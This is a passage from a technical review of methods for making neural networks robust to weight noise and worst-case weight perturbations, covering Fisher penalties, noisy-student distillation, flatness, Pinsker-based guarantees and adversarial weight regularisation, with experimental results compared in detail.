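The training loss combines the ordinary squared error with the negative logarithm of the box's volume, so minimizing it favors a low error and a large box. Like the output-divergence penalty, the condition compares the network with a perturbed version of itself and does not use the labels. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber note that other researchers would call it a robustness or fault-tolerance condition.

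The algorithm draws no random perturbations. It works with derivatives of the outputs, and a second condition requires a change of Δw_i to disturb the outputs equally for every weight. The resulting penalty contains, for each training input, the term

½ Σ_i log Σ_k (∂o_k/∂w_i)²,

plus a term for the overall size of the box. If the outputs are the means of Gaussian distributions with variance 1, the inner sum is the diagonal Fisher entry F_ii for that input. Flat minimum search thus penalises a sum of logarithms of these entries where the Gaussian penalty uses their plain sum. The logarithm makes a real difference, because halving F_ii then earns the same reward for an unimportant weight as for an important one. Training gains by making minor weights completely irrelevant, and in the experiments many weights and units did drop out.

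In one experiment, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber trained ten pairs of small networks on 200 noisy points in two classes. The lowest possible error rate was 9.27%. Ordinary training ended 1.1 to 1.4 percentage points above it, and flat minimum search at most 0.25 points. Flat minimum search left only one of the 20 hidden units active, and its incoming weight had grown to 30 in absolute value, the largest the program allowed. A sigmoid unit with such a large weight has a nearly constant output for most inputs, so small changes to the weight hardly matter. In the logistic model, too, a larger weight makes F smaller.

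These experiments measured error on new data with unperturbed weights. They support the idea that flatness can help generalisation, but they do not test whether flat minimum search protects a network against noise.

### Variational weight noise

Graves gave training with noisy weights a description-length interpretation as well. In *Practical Variational Inference for Neural Networks* (Graves, 2011), every weight has a Gaussian distribution with its own mean μ_i and variance σ_i² instead of a single value. Training minimises

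E_{w∼Q}[−log p_w(labels | inputs)] + D_KL(Q ‖ P),

where Q is the distribution over weights and P is a prior distribution, chosen before any data are seen or fitted along with Q. The first term is the expected length of a message that transmits the training labels using a network drawn from Q. The second is the length of the message that describes the weights to the precision Q requires. The KL divergence here compares distributions over weights, not over outputs.

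With fixed variances and a uniform prior, only the first term affects training, and the method reduces to noise injection. When training can also adjust the variances, it chooses how much noise each weight should receive. Graves shows that the expected loss changes with σ_i² at a rate of ½h_i, where h_i is the average second derivative of the total loss with respect to weight i. If P is Gaussian with variance s², setting the derivative of the whole objective to zero gives

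1/σ_i² = 1/s² + h_i.

Weights that have little effect on the loss get noise almost as large as the prior's, and weights with high curvature get much less. To avoid computing the second derivatives h_i, Graves replaces them with squared gradients computed with the training labels, which is the empirical Fisher approximation.

He tested the method on TIMIT, a speech benchmark in which the network transcribes recordings into phonemes. A recurrent network with 139,536 weights had an error rate of 27.1% after ordinary training, 25.4% with fixed noise of σ = 0.075 and 23.8% with adaptive noise. He switched the noise off during testing, so these gains too are improvements in generalisation.

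Graves then pruned the last of these networks by removing weights whose mean was small relative to their learned noise. Removing 78% of the weights raised the error rate only from 23.8% to 24.0% before any retraining. This result is closer to a test of robustness, but he did not prune an ordinarily trained network for comparison. His rule also differs from magnitude pruning because it can keep a small weight with very little noise.

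### A Fisher-based substitute for the divergence

Kadambi (2019), in *Robust Networks*, a master's thesis, put the quadratic approximation itself into the loss. His objective is

L(w) + (λ/2) δᵀFδ,

with F reduced to its diagonal. The penalty is then (λ/2) Σ_i F_ii δ_i², a sum of squared perturbations in which the sensitive weights count for more. It doesn't require the perturbed copy's outputs.

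Kadambi took the diagonal from the running averages kept by Adam, a common training algorithm. Adam averages the gradient over a batch and then squares it, whereas the empirical Fisher squares each example's gradient and then averages. In the logistic model, when 88% of the labels are 1, the mean of the squared gradients is 0.105. The positive and negative gradients cancel on average, so the expected square of the mean over a batch of 128 is only 0.105/128, or 0.0008. Kadambi warns that the estimate from Adam can differ significantly from the proper one.

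Kadambi compared the resulting formula with the true divergence for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. They agreed well when the average absolute change per weight was about 0.003. For larger perturbations the formula could be far off, and for smaller ones it was too low. Kadambi suggests it was too low because squaring small perturbations makes the formula very small. But the true divergence also shrinks with the square of the perturbation, so with a correct F the ratio of the two would get closer to 1 as the perturbations shrink. A persistent shortfall points instead to an error in the estimate of F, such as the one from squaring batch averages. In that case, the two might agree at 0.003 only because their differently shaped curves cross there.

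Isik and colleagues trained with stronger noise than this. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.006 changes a weight by 0.0048 on average, and noise with σ = 0.01 changes it by 0.008. The comparison is rough because the two ResNet-18s may have had weights of different sizes, but it suggests that ½σ² tr F may describe the published penalty only loosely.

The estimate was more useful for ranking weights. When Kadambi added more noise to the weights with larger Fisher entries, the network lost more accuracy than when all weights received equal noise of the same average magnitude, as the quadratic formula predicts.

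He also checked whether keeping only the diagonal of F was the weak point. A Hessian-vector product, a way of multiplying a vector by the full matrix of second derivatives without storing that matrix, includes all the off-diagonal terms. He compared the two on a network with two hidden layers of 512 units, trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST. The test noise had a non-zero mean μ between 0.01 and 0.1, the same for every weight. For such noise the expected divergence is approximately

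½μ² Σ_{i,j} F_ij + ½σ² tr F,

so the off-diagonal terms should matter. Both estimates improved accuracy under perturbation compared with training without the penalty, but the diagonal one did better. Kadambi's explanation is that the Hessian-vector product varied a lot from batch to batch, whereas Adam's estimate was an average over many batches. This is plausible, but he did not test it by averaging the product over more batches.

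### Zero-mean noise

Kadambi next applied the method to simulated analogue noise with mean zero. He took a trained LeNet-5, a small image classifier, with 8-bit values and retrained it on FashionMNIST, a benchmark of clothing pictures. The retraining lasted 25 passes through the data and used noise injection, either alone or with an added penalty. The standard deviation of the noise was a fixed fraction of each layer's weight range, between 1% and 10% in the tests. Adding the Fisher penalty gave no improvement over noise injection alone, and neither did adding a penalty that weighted all squared perturbations equally.

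Kadambi explains this through the weight update. He treats F as a constant, so the penalty contributes λFδ to the gradient. If δ has mean zero, then E[λFδ] = λF E[δ] = 0, and the penalty has no average effect on training. He concludes that neither penalty can effectively protect a network against zero-mean noise.

The calculation is correct for his update, but Fδ is not the gradient of the penalty for this kind of noise. The full derivative of ½δᵀF(w)δ with respect to a weight w_k is

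(∂δ/∂w_k)ᵀFδ + ½ δᵀ(∂F/∂w_k)δ.

Kadambi drops the second term and keeps the first, assuming that δ_k changes one-for-one with w_k. This makes sense for quantisation, where he defines δ as w − Q(w). The rounded value Q(w) stays the same until w crosses a threshold, so moving w towards Q(w) reduces δ. His update therefore shrinks the perturbation, and F determines which weights move fastest.

Random noise does not shrink when a weight moves. If δ is independent of w, the first term is zero and the second is the entire gradient. (In his experiment the noise also depends slightly on the largest and smallest weights in each layer, since they set its scale.) Averaged over draws, the second term is

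½σ² tr(∂F/∂w_k),

the derivative of ½σ² tr F. It is generally not zero, because moving the weights can take the network to a place where F is smaller.

In the logistic model, F falls at a rate of 0.080 per unit of w at w = 2. With σ = 0.1, the expected penalty has a gradient of ½ × 0.01 × (−0.080) = −0.0004, which pushes the weight upwards, but the update that treats F as constant averages exactly zero. The gradient is tiny because the model has only one weight. In a large network, the trace of F sums over all the weights, and a mean divergence of 0.1 at σ = 0.01 would correspond to a trace of 2,000.

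This gradient also remains if the clean outputs are treated as constants, an option Isik and colleagues leave open. For label 1, the derivative through the perturbed copy is then p_{w+δ} − p_w. Its average is also about −0.0004, because the logistic curve bends downwards at w = 2, so zero-mean noise lowers the average probability. The null result therefore applies to Kadambi's substitute with its fixed F, and the output-divergence penalty remains untested.

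Weighting by F brought little benefit even where his update does have an average effect. When he quantised LeNet-5, the Fisher penalty usually gave about the same accuracy as the unweighted one. It did best with 1-bit weights and 32-bit activations, reaching 91.6%, compared with 91.3% for the unweighted penalty and 90.8% with no penalty. He computed F once, after ordinary training, and added 0.005 to each diagonal entry for numerical stability. If most of the entries were much smaller than that, the two penalties were nearly the same. The forward pass also used rounded weights, so moving a stored weight closer to its rounded value did not change the network's outputs.

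The zero-mean experiment would have been a hard test even for the true penalty, because all its networks were retrained with noise injection. Noise injection already penalises tr H_L, which is nearly the same as tr F on a well-fitted network. Still, distillation from a fixed teacher, which compares the output distributions directly, improved on noise injection under the same noise.

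## Matching a noisy network to a fixed clean teacher

Distillation trains one network, the *student*, to reproduce the outputs of a second network, the *teacher*, whose weights stay fixed. In *noisy-student distillation*, every training step adds new noise to the student's weights and none to the teacher's. Isik and colleagues write the loss as

L(w) = (1 − λ) E_{x,y,δ}[−log p_{w+δ}(y|x)] + λ E_{x,δ}[D_KL(p_v(·|x) ‖ p_{w+δ}(·|x))],

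where w stands for the student's weights and v for the teacher's. In the output-divergence penalty, the reference distribution comes from w itself, so it changes as training proceeds. Here it comes from v and never changes. The task loss also uses the noisy weights, so training never runs the student without noise. Each step needs a forward pass through the teacher and a forward and a backward pass through the student, which is less than the penalty's two of each.

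### Temperature

Distillation usually softens the outputs before comparing them. It divides the logits z_i by a number T, the *temperature*, so that the probabilities become

q_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_k exp(z_k/T).

Kadambi gives the example of a street picture with the label "pedestrian" that also contains a bicycle.

| Temperature | Pedestrian | Biker | Dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
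| 4 | 0.56 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| 12 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.28 |

For a picture of a pedestrian, the label gives only the correct class, while the teacher's probabilities also rank the wrong ones. A higher temperature gives that ranking more weight in the loss.

As far as they know, Zhou, Kadambi and colleagues (2020), in *Noisy Machines*, were the first to combine distillation with noise injection. Their loss adds αT² times the cross-entropy between the softened outputs of teacher and student to the ordinary task loss. This cross-entropy equals the KL divergence plus the entropy of the teacher's outputs, which is constant, so minimising one minimises the other. The factor T² keeps the term from fading at high temperatures. If the student's logits differ from the teacher's by small amounts Δz_y, then

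T² D_KL ≈ ½ Var_{y∼q}(Δz_y),

with q the teacher's softened probabilities. Suppose that noise swaps the student's logits for "biker" and "dog". The term is 0.04 at T = 1 and 0.41 at T = 4, although the student's answer is "pedestrian" either way.

### When distillation equals the penalty

Kadambi points out that if teacher and student have the same architecture and the student's weights are v + δ, the distillation loss at T = 1 equals the output-divergence penalty, D_KL(p_v ‖ p_{v+δ}), plus a constant. If the student starts as a copy of the teacher, this holds at the first step, and the loss has the same gradient as the penalty with the clean outputs treated as constants. After one update the student's weights w differ from v, and the two objectives are no longer equivalent. In Kadambi's quantisation experiments they were never equivalent, because he had already trained the student separately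 with rounded weights.

For weak Gaussian noise, a Taylor expansion shows what remains of the penalty:

E_δ[D_KL(p_v ‖ p_{w+δ})] ≈ D_KL(p_v ‖ p_w) + ½σ² tr H,

where H is the Hessian of the first term. If the clean student reproduces the teacher's outputs, H is the student's Fisher matrix. The loss is therefore low when the clean student agrees with the teacher and its Fisher trace is small. Noise injection has the same expansion with the data's labels in place of the teacher's probabilities. Noisy-student distillation at T = 1 is in fact noise injection with different labels, and Klein also describes it as an extension of noisy training.

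A fixed teacher removes one way of lowering the divergence without making the answers more stable, which is to shrink the logits. In the earlier three-class example, halving all the logits cut the output-divergence penalty from 0.085 to 0.025. With a teacher whose outputs stay at (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), halving the student's logits raises the divergence from 0.085 to 0.17. A student with constant outputs also does badly, because its outputs don't match the teacher's.

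As with the penalty, the network can still reduce the noise's relative effect by increasing its weights. Zhou and colleagues found that this soon happened when the noise had a fixed size and nothing limited the weights. They tried rescaling the noise after every update, but clipping the weights to a fixed range gave more stable training and better results.

A fixed teacher is also a disadvantage when its function is hard to compute with noisy weights. Distillation keeps training the student to match that function, whereas the penalty allows the clean network to move to an easier one that fits the labels equally well.

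Using a teacher makes comparisons with noise injection harder to interpret. The teacher may be larger or more accurate than the student, and even a teacher of the same size supplies information about which classes resemble each other. This can make the student more accurate at every noise level, including zero, so higher accuracy under noise is weak evidence of lower sensitivity to noise unless the experiment also reports clean accuracy.

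### The mutual-information argument

Zhou and colleagues justify using a teacher by arguing that weight noise reduces a network's capacity to learn. The mutual information between an input X and an output Y is

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X),

where H(Y) is the entropy of the output and H(Y|X) is the entropy that remains once the input is known. A noise-free network always gives the same output for the same image, so H(Y|X) = 0. With noisy weights the output varies from run to run, H(Y|X) rises and the mutual information falls.

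They estimated the mutual information for a LeNet on MNIST by running 200 training images through the network 100 times each with different noise and sorting each of the ten output probabilities into four bins. It fell towards zero as the noise grew, faster in a version with two extra layers and more slowly in a version with wider layers. They attributed the slower fall to redundant paths through the wide network. The three networks ranked in the same order by accuracy under noise. Since distillation is an established way to train students of low capacity, they expected it to help noisy students too.

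The argument holds when noise makes a network's output independent of its input, because such a network can't learn anything. It proves less at moderate noise, because identifying one of ten equally common classes takes only ln 10 ≈ 2.3 nats of information, and the output can lose any other information about the image without causing errors. The estimates also describe networks trained without noise, so they don't show how much a network could learn with noise throughout training. Zhou and colleagues offer the link to distillation only as an intuition.

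Their other explanation is that dividing the logits by T makes the student's outputs less sensitive to its weights, which may stabilise training. But the factor T² in their loss largely cancels this effect on the gradients, and the finished network runs at T = 1.

### The results of Zhou and colleagues

They start with an ordinarily trained network, clip its weights, usually at two standard deviations from zero in each layer, and train it further until it recovers its accuracy. This network becomes the teacher, and the student starts with the same weights. The student's forward pass adds Gaussian noise to the weights, with standard deviation η(W_max − W_min), where W_max and W_min are the ends of the clipping range. The backward pass uses the clean weights.

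With a symmetric range, W_max − W_min is twice W_max, so a given η means twice as much noise here as in the work of Joshi and colleagues. The device noise they measured, 3.8% of W_max, corresponds to η = 0.019. Zhou and colleagues tested a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10 at five noise levels from η = 0.02 to 0.11, which is from about that device noise to nearly six times as much. They retrained the network for 150 passes through the data with α = 1 and temperature T = 6, then repeated this with α = 0, which is noise injection. Temperatures between 2 and 10 worked best.

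With distillation, the network tolerated about 40% more noise than with noise injection, measured by the standard deviation σ. The paper's main claim of almost twice the noise tolerance refers to noise power, σ², since 1.4² is 1.96. The baseline is the paper's own run of noise injection, reported as confirming the results of Joshi and colleagues.

On ImageNet, they retrained a ResNet-50 for 30 passes with the same α and T.

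| ResNet-50 accuracy | η = 0.02 | η = 0.04 | η = 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 73.0% | 64.4% | 46.3% |
| Noise injection | 73.5% | 70.1% | 65.3% |
| Distillation with noise | 74.0% | 71.4% | 67.5% |

Distillation's lead over noise injection grows from 0.5 to 2.2 points, but most of the recovered accuracy at η = 0.06 comes from noise injection. For zero noise, Zhou and colleagues list the original network's accuracy of 74.9% for all three methods, so these results do not show whether the teacher also raised clean accuracy.

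Their experiment with a 4-bit ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 is more informative. Without noise, the full-precision teacher reached 93.9% accuracy and the quantised network 92.9%. Noise at η = 0.073 reduced the quantised network's accuracy to 80.9%, and training with noise injection raised this to 90.3%. Distillation kept the loss of accuracy within one percentage point up to about η = 0.07. At η = 0.057, noise lowered the accuracy of the network trained by noise injection by about 2.1 points and that of the distilled network by about 0.6. The distilled network was slightly less accurate than the other without noise, so its advantage under noise did not come from being a better classifier in general.

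Zhou and colleagues also let the noise strength vary by 20% over time and by 20% between weights. With an average η of 0.1, the ResNet-32 reached 92.9% after distillation, 91.8% after noise injection and 90.1% without retraining. The last figure is hard to reconcile with their remark that the network performs very poorly under noise without retraining. In this test, there was little accuracy to recover.

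### Kadambi's comparison

Kadambi, a co-author of *Noisy Machines*, found smaller gains in his thesis. In his LeNet-5 experiment with zero-mean noise, the network distilled at T = 4 tolerated nearly 20% more noise at 90% accuracy than networks trained with noise injection alone, the Fisher penalty or the unweighted squared-error penalty. For an 8-bit ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where he tested only distillation and noise injection, distillation's advantage was about 12% at 92% accuracy and 15% at 91%. In noise power, these gains are 25% to 44%, well short of a factor of two. His temperature, networks and length of retraining all differ from those of Zhou and colleagues, so there is no single obvious reason for the gap.

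He also compared the methods on quantisation. The baseline trains with rounded weights in the forward pass and treats rounding as the identity function in the backward pass, because the derivative of rounding is zero almost everywhere. The other three methods start from that network and train it further. The teacher is a full-precision network with 92.8% accuracy for LeNet-5 and 94.4% for ResNet-18. Each figure is an average over five trials.

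| Network, activation bits / weight bits | Baseline | Fisher | Squared error | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, 8/8 | 92.7% | 92.6% | 92.5% | 93.1% |
| LeNet-5, 2/2 | 88.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90.1% |
| LeNet-5, 2/1 | 85.5% | 86.9% | 86.8% | 88.2% |
| ResNet-18, 4/4 | 93.4% | 93.4% | 93.4% | 94.2% |
| ResNet-18, 4/1 | 90.7% | 91.2% | 91.3% | 91.4% |
| ResNet-18, 2/2 | 89.3% | 89.4% | 89.4% | 89.9% |
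| ResNet-18, 32/2 | 93.5% | 93.6% | 93.6% | 93.9% |

Distillation performs best in every row, though several of its leads are smaller than the spread between trials. Its lead is clear on ResNet-18 with 4-bit weights and activations. Kadambi argues that distillation succeeds because it minimises the KL divergence directly and because the teacher's logits carry information about how categories relate. The first row suggests that the second reason matters, because the 8-bit student is slightly more accurate than its full-precision teacher, whereas a student that only preserved the teacher's outputs would have matched it. Extra training alone is unlikely to explain this, since the Fisher and squared-error networks had the same 25 additional passes and did not improve.

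### A higher Fisher trace with better accuracy

While training the quantised ResNet-18s, Kadambi tracked the trace of the Fisher matrix. Distillation increased it greatly, whereas the Fisher and squared-error penalties kept it constant or raised it slightly. Distillation also increased the mean squared difference between the weights and their rounded values, yet it gave the most accurate networks. Kadambi concludes that distillation had found a sharper minimum that still generalised better.

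This result counts against any theory that explains all robustness by flatness, but its scope is narrow. The trace governs the average effect of independent random noise. Rounding produces one particular δ, and these networks trained with that δ in the forward pass, so the loss rewarded good outputs only at the rounded weights. With random noise in the student's weights, the expansion above contains the trace. Kadambi does not report the trace for his noise experiments, so we don't know whether it also rose there.

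The measurement may be misleading. His training algorithms estimate the Fisher diagonal from squared gradients of the loss. If he did the same during distillation, the gradients included the new distillation term, and the estimate could have jumped because the loss had changed. The Fisher trace also depends on the scale of the weights. Halving the weights of batch-normalised layers quadruples those layers' contribution to it, even when the rescaling changes neither the outputs nor the damage from rounding.

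### Distillation with and without noise

Isik and colleagues tested what a teacher does for robustness when training includes no noise, which neither Kadambi nor Zhou and colleagues did. They trained a slim ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 in three ways: ordinary training, distillation from the larger ResNet-18, and distillation with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.01 on the student's weights. They used T = 1.5 and weighted the labels and the teacher equally. The results are averages over five runs. In all the phase-change tests, the storage scheme scales small and large weights differently and gives large weights more cells.

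| Test condition | Ordinary training | Clean distillation | Noisy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 92.5% | 92.9% | 93.0% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.01 | 86.4% | 89.1% | 90.6% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.02 | 45.4% | 65.5% | 77.8% |
| Phase-change memory, 3 cells per weight | 48.4% | 73.4% | 81.8% |
| Phase-change memory, 1 cell per weight, more for sensitive weights | 29.7% | 38.2% | 69.5% |
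| The same, with signs stored separately | 88.4% | 89.0% | 91.1% |

In the fifth row, noisy distillation raises accuracy 40 points above ordinary training, and clean distillation accounts for only about a fifth of that gain. But in the two Gaussian tests and the three-cell test, clean distillation alone gives 62% to 75% of the improvement. Some of these figures are uncertain, with a standard deviation across runs of 14 points for the 48.4% and 7 points for the 38.2%.

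Clean distillation can also make a network less robust. On MNIST, Isik and colleagues distilled a LeNet into a small fully connected network and tested it with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.1. Accuracy was 77.7% after ordinary training, 58.9% after clean distillation, and 93.8% after distillation with noise of the same strength. A teacher's effect on robustness seems to depend on the networks and the task. Adding noise of suitable strength during distillation helped in both cases. Isik and colleagues did not train these students with noise but without a teacher, so we cannot tell from their results how much the teacher adds to noise injection alone.

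### Labels and teacher outputs under the same noise

*ABNAT* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) makes that missing comparison for a small vision transformer on CIFAR-100. The teacher is a frozen copy of the student's starting checkpoint, so it has no advantage in size or training. The simulated hardware stores each bit of an 8-bit weight in its own cell, with an error of relative standard deviation σ. It also adds error from the readout circuits, so not all of the noise is in the weights. Training and test noise have the same strength, and each accuracy is averaged over 30 noise draws.

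| Training | σ = 0.05 | σ = 0.10 | σ = 0.15 | σ = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 86.3% | 64.3% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Noise injection (labels only) | 85.0% | 79.2% | 71.5% | 58.9% |
| Noisy distillation (teacher only) | 87.2% | 82.6% | 75.0% | 63.3% |
| Labels and teacher | 87.2% | 82.7% | 75.0% | 62.5% |

Averaged over the four levels, training on the teacher's outputs gave 3.4 points higher accuracy than training on the labels, and using both brought no further gain. These runs used T = 1, so the advantage does not require a high temperature. In a version of the method that also matches the transformer's attention maps (which record how strongly each part of the image draws on the others), changing T from 0.5 to 8 moved the average accuracy by less than one point. Matching the attention maps as well as the outputs raised that average from 76.8% to 80.1%, so it helps to preserve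 more than the output distributions.

Much of the teacher's advantage seems to come from preserving what the checkpoint had already learned. At σ = 0.05, noise injection left the network less accurate than no retraining, while distillation improved it. Yao and colleagues also tested the networks trained at σ = 0.20 without noise. Noise injection gave 69.6%, and labels with the teacher gave 72.5%. The teacher therefore added 2.9 points without noise and 3.6 points with it, and noise lowered the two networks' accuracy by similar amounts, 10.7 and 10.1 points. Zhou and colleagues saw the opposite in their 4-bit ResNet-18, where the distilled network was slightly less accurate without noise but lost much less accuracy when noise was added.

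None of these experiments compares the student with its own current clean outputs, so they don't separate the benefit of comparing outputs from the benefit of a frozen reference. To make that comparison, the set-up of Yao and colleagues would only need to compute the reference outputs from the student's clean weights at each step instead of from the original checkpoint.

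## Worst-case perturbations and provable bounds

Noise injection, noisy-student distillation and the output-divergence penalty all train a network on random noise, so they make it robust on average. A network that withstands almost every random change can still fail under one particular change of the same size, and attackers look for such changes. Weng, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Certificated Model Robustness Against Weight Perturbations*, cite fault-injection attacks that slightly alter the weights of a single layer so that the network mislabels chosen images but still labels others correctly. Pruning and rounding also change weights in non-random ways, so robustness to Gaussian noise on average does not guarantee that a network will withstand them.

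### How far the worst case can exceed the average

Even in a single layer, a worst-case perturbation can change the output much more than random noise of similar size. Suppose the last layer of a classifier receives 512 features, all equal to 1, so each logit is a sum of 512 weights. The gap between two logits then depends on 1,024 weights. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.01 changes the gap by a random amount with standard deviation 0.01 × √1024 = 0.32, because most of the errors cancel. If each weight instead changes by 0.01, with the signs chosen so that every change moves the gap in the same direction, the gap shifts by 10.24.

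The quadratic approximation extends this to whole networks. Gaussian noise on d weights gives a mean divergence of K = ½σ² tr F, and when d is large its length ‖δ‖ is close to √d·σ. Among all perturbations of that length, the most damaging one points in the direction to which the outputs are most sensitive. The largest eigenvalue of F, e_max, measures the sensitivity in that direction, and the divergence there is

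½(√d·σ)² e_max = dK · e_max / tr F.

The trace is the sum of the d nonnegative eigenvalues, so e_max lies between tr F/d and tr F. The worst divergence therefore lies between K, when the outputs are equally sensitive in every direction, and dK, when all the sensitivity is in one direction. This range follows from the quadratic formula and holds only where the formula does. It is not a published finding.

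For a ResNet-18 with 11 million weights and K = 0.01, the upper end would be 110,000, far beyond the point where the approximation breaks down. But the same algebra also applies to short perturbations. If all the sensitivity lies in one direction, a perturbation of length σ in that direction, about 1/3,300 of the length of a typical noise vector, produces a divergence of K. If σ = 0.01 and the change is spread evenly over the weights, each weight would move by only 0.000003.

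Random tests would almost never reveal such a direction, because the component of Gaussian noise along any fixed direction has standard deviation σ, whereas the worst perturbation of typical length has a component of 3,300σ. Training on random noise protects only indirectly. It lowers the sum of the eigenvalues, and no eigenvalue can exceed that sum, but it can leave one large eigenvalue among many small ones. Penalizing the worst perturbation of a given length lowers e_max directly.

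Limits on hardware errors and rounding usually apply to each weight separately. If every weight moves up or down by exactly σ, the diagonal entries of F contribute K to the divergence regardless of the signs. The worst case exceeds K because of the off-diagonal entries, which don't affect the Gaussian average. These entries increase the divergence when the signs make the effects of different weights add up, as in the last-layer example.

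### When a small divergence guarantees the same answer

*Pinsker's inequality* states that the total variation between two distributions is at most √(D_KL/2). The absolute differences in probability therefore add up to at most √(2D_KL). Suppose that the clean network prefers label a to the runner-up b by a gap of p(a) − p(b). For the perturbed copy to prefer any other label, the fall in the probability of a and the rise in that of the other label must together at least equal this gap. The answer therefore cannot change if

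p(a) − p(b) > √(2 D_KL(p ‖ q)).

A divergence of 0.02 requires a gap of 0.2, and one of 0.08 requires a gap of 0.4. At a divergence of 0.5, the required gap reaches 1, so the inequality no longer guarantees anything.

With two labels, the guarantee is close to the best possible. If the clean probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, a copy that gives both labels 0.5 has a divergence of 0.0201. With more labels, the guarantee can be too conservative. If the top two probabilities are 0.3 and 0.1, the gap is again 0.2, but the smallest divergence at which they become equal is 0.052.

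The guarantee applies to one input and one perturbed copy, but the output-divergence penalty is an average over many inputs and many perturbed copies. A mean of 0.02 could come from a divergence of 2 in 1% of the cases and zero in the rest. Since divergences are never negative, at most 10% of the cases can reach 0.2 when the mean is 0.02. In the other 90% or more, a gap of √0.4 ≈ 0.63 is enough to keep the answer the same.

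On analogue hardware, the bad cases may all occur on the same chip. If the sensitivity is spread over many directions in weight space, every chip has nearly the same divergence. If it is all in one direction, the divergence is its mean, K, times the square of a standard normal variable, and one chip in 20 exceeds 3.8K. The mean over chips does not show this difference, and it applies only to the inputs and noise distribution used to compute it.

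### A penalty on the most damaging perturbation

Büchel, Faber and Muir (2021), in *Network insensitivity to parameter noise via adversarial regularization*, replace the average over δ with a maximum:

L(w) = E_{x,y}[−log p_w(y|x)] + β max_{δ∈B(w)} E_x[D_KL(p_w(·|x) ‖ p_{w+δ}(·|x))].

*Network Insensitivity to Parameter Noise via Parameter Attack During Training* (ICLR 2022) uses a loss modelled on TRADES, a method that penalises the difference between a network's outputs on an ordinary input and on a maliciously altered one. The paper's loss applies the alteration to the weights instead of the input.

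The budget B(w) is the set of perturbations over which the maximum is taken. Each weight may move by up to a fraction ζ of its own absolute value, so |δ_j| ≤ ζ|w_j|. Büchel and colleagues chose this budget because they wanted to run networks on neuromorphic chips, which use analogue circuits modelled on neurons. They measured parameters on one such chip with an oscilloscope and found roughly Gaussian errors whose standard deviation grew in proportion to the intended value.

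The relative budget also prevents the network from lowering the penalty by scaling up its weights. Büchel and colleagues found that the weights grew when the attack during training had a fixed size, but not when it was relative. In another test, they forced the weights of one small network to grow to about 2 and kept those of another near 0.2. The two performed similarly without noise, but under fixed noise with σ = 0.2, the first became steadily more robust while the second continued to perform poorly.

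Unlike fixed-size noise, small relative errors almost never change a weight's sign. No weight can change sign within a budget of ζ < 1, and a Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 0.1|w_j| would have to reach ten standard deviations to change the sign.

Finding the exact maximum is impractical, so Büchel and colleagues approximate it by *projected gradient ascent*. For each batch, the procedure is as follows.

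1. Add a small random error to each weight, in proportion to its size.
2. Compute the derivative of the divergence with respect to the perturbed weights.
3. Move each perturbed weight by ζ|w_j|/N in the direction that raises the divergence, and return any weight that has left the budget to its edge.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been N moves.
5. Add β times the resulting divergence to the clean task loss, and update the original weights w to lower the total.

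The random start is necessary because the divergence has zero gradient at δ = 0. Away from zero, the gradient is approximately Fδ, which is largest in sensitive directions, so the steps tend to turn δ towards those directions.

Since the budget depends on w, the perturbation changes when training updates w. If the search has moved a positive weight to 1.1 times its value, a small increase in that weight raises the perturbed weight by 1.1 times as much. Büchel and colleagues include this factor in the derivative but ignore the effect of one weight on another's perturbation. The search multiplies training time by roughly N, but a single step already gave good results in tests with a ResNet-32.

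### What related methods maximise

*Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM)* trains on the task loss at a nearby, unfavourable point in weight space. It approximates the loss L as linear around w, and the perturbation of length ρ that raises this approximation most is

δ = ρ ∇L(w) / ‖∇L(w)‖.

SAM computes the gradient of the loss at w + δ and uses it to update w. *Regularizing Neural Networks via Adversarial Model Perturbation* introduces AMP, which also trains on the loss under the worst perturbation within a norm limit but searches for that perturbation by projected gradient ascent. *Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP)* alters both the inputs and the weights to raise the loss, because it is meant to protect networks against maliciously altered inputs.

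| Method | Quantity it maximises over δ | Original purpose |
|---|---|---|
| SAM | linear approximation of the task loss | better accuracy on new data |
| AMP | task loss | better accuracy on new data |
| AWP | task loss on altered inputs | robustness to altered inputs |
| Büchel and colleagues | divergence from the clean outputs | robustness to weight errors |

An attack on the task loss searches for perturbations that make the correct labels less likely, while an attack on the divergence searches for any change in the outputs, including one that corrects a mistake. The two attacks are nearly the same on training examples that the network has fitted well.

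Büchel and colleagues argue that the attack needs a separate loss, because training on the loss that the attack maximised would just undo the attack and the network would learn nothing. That would be true if training updated the attacked weights, but SAM and AWP apply the gradient to the clean weights, and AWP improved on ordinary training in Büchel and colleagues' experiments. Jacobson and colleagues found that SAM can produce noise-robust networks, but that its gradients vanish when the perturbation is large.

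### Results under attack and under random errors

Büchel and colleagues trained a convolutional network with about 500,000 weights on FashionMNIST. They also trained two spiking networks, whose units communicate by pulses, with about 65,000 weights each. One recognised six spoken commands, and the other sorted electrocardiogram (ECG) recordings into four classes.

On FashionMNIST, their attack with ζ = 0.1 reduced an ordinarily trained network's accuracy from 91.4% to 17.5%, while a random perturbation of the same size reduced it only to 90.6%. This is direct evidence that a network can be robust on average but very fragile in the worst case. A network trained with the worst-case penalty at β = 0.1 had 92.0% accuracy without perturbation and 78.4% under the attack.

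A method can seem more robust than it is if it is tested with the same attack it was trained on, so Büchel and colleagues also tested the networks with an attack on the task loss, which AWP uses in training and their own method does not. Their networks still withstood larger attacks than networks trained with the other methods. However, both tests use gradients to search for damaging perturbations, and a better search might find worse ones.

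For random errors, Büchel and colleagues drew Gaussian perturbations with standard deviation ζ|w_j| and averaged accuracy over 100 draws, using two trained networks per method. Noise injection used relative noise of 0.3 during training, and dropout switched off each unit with probability 0.3. They adapted AWP to the relative budget but not AMP, which puts AMP at a disadvantage. The final row of the table combines noise injection with the worst-case penalty.

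| Training | Clothing, no noise | Clothing, ζ = 0.5 | ECG, no noise | ECG, ζ = 0.5 | Speech, no noise | Speech, ζ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
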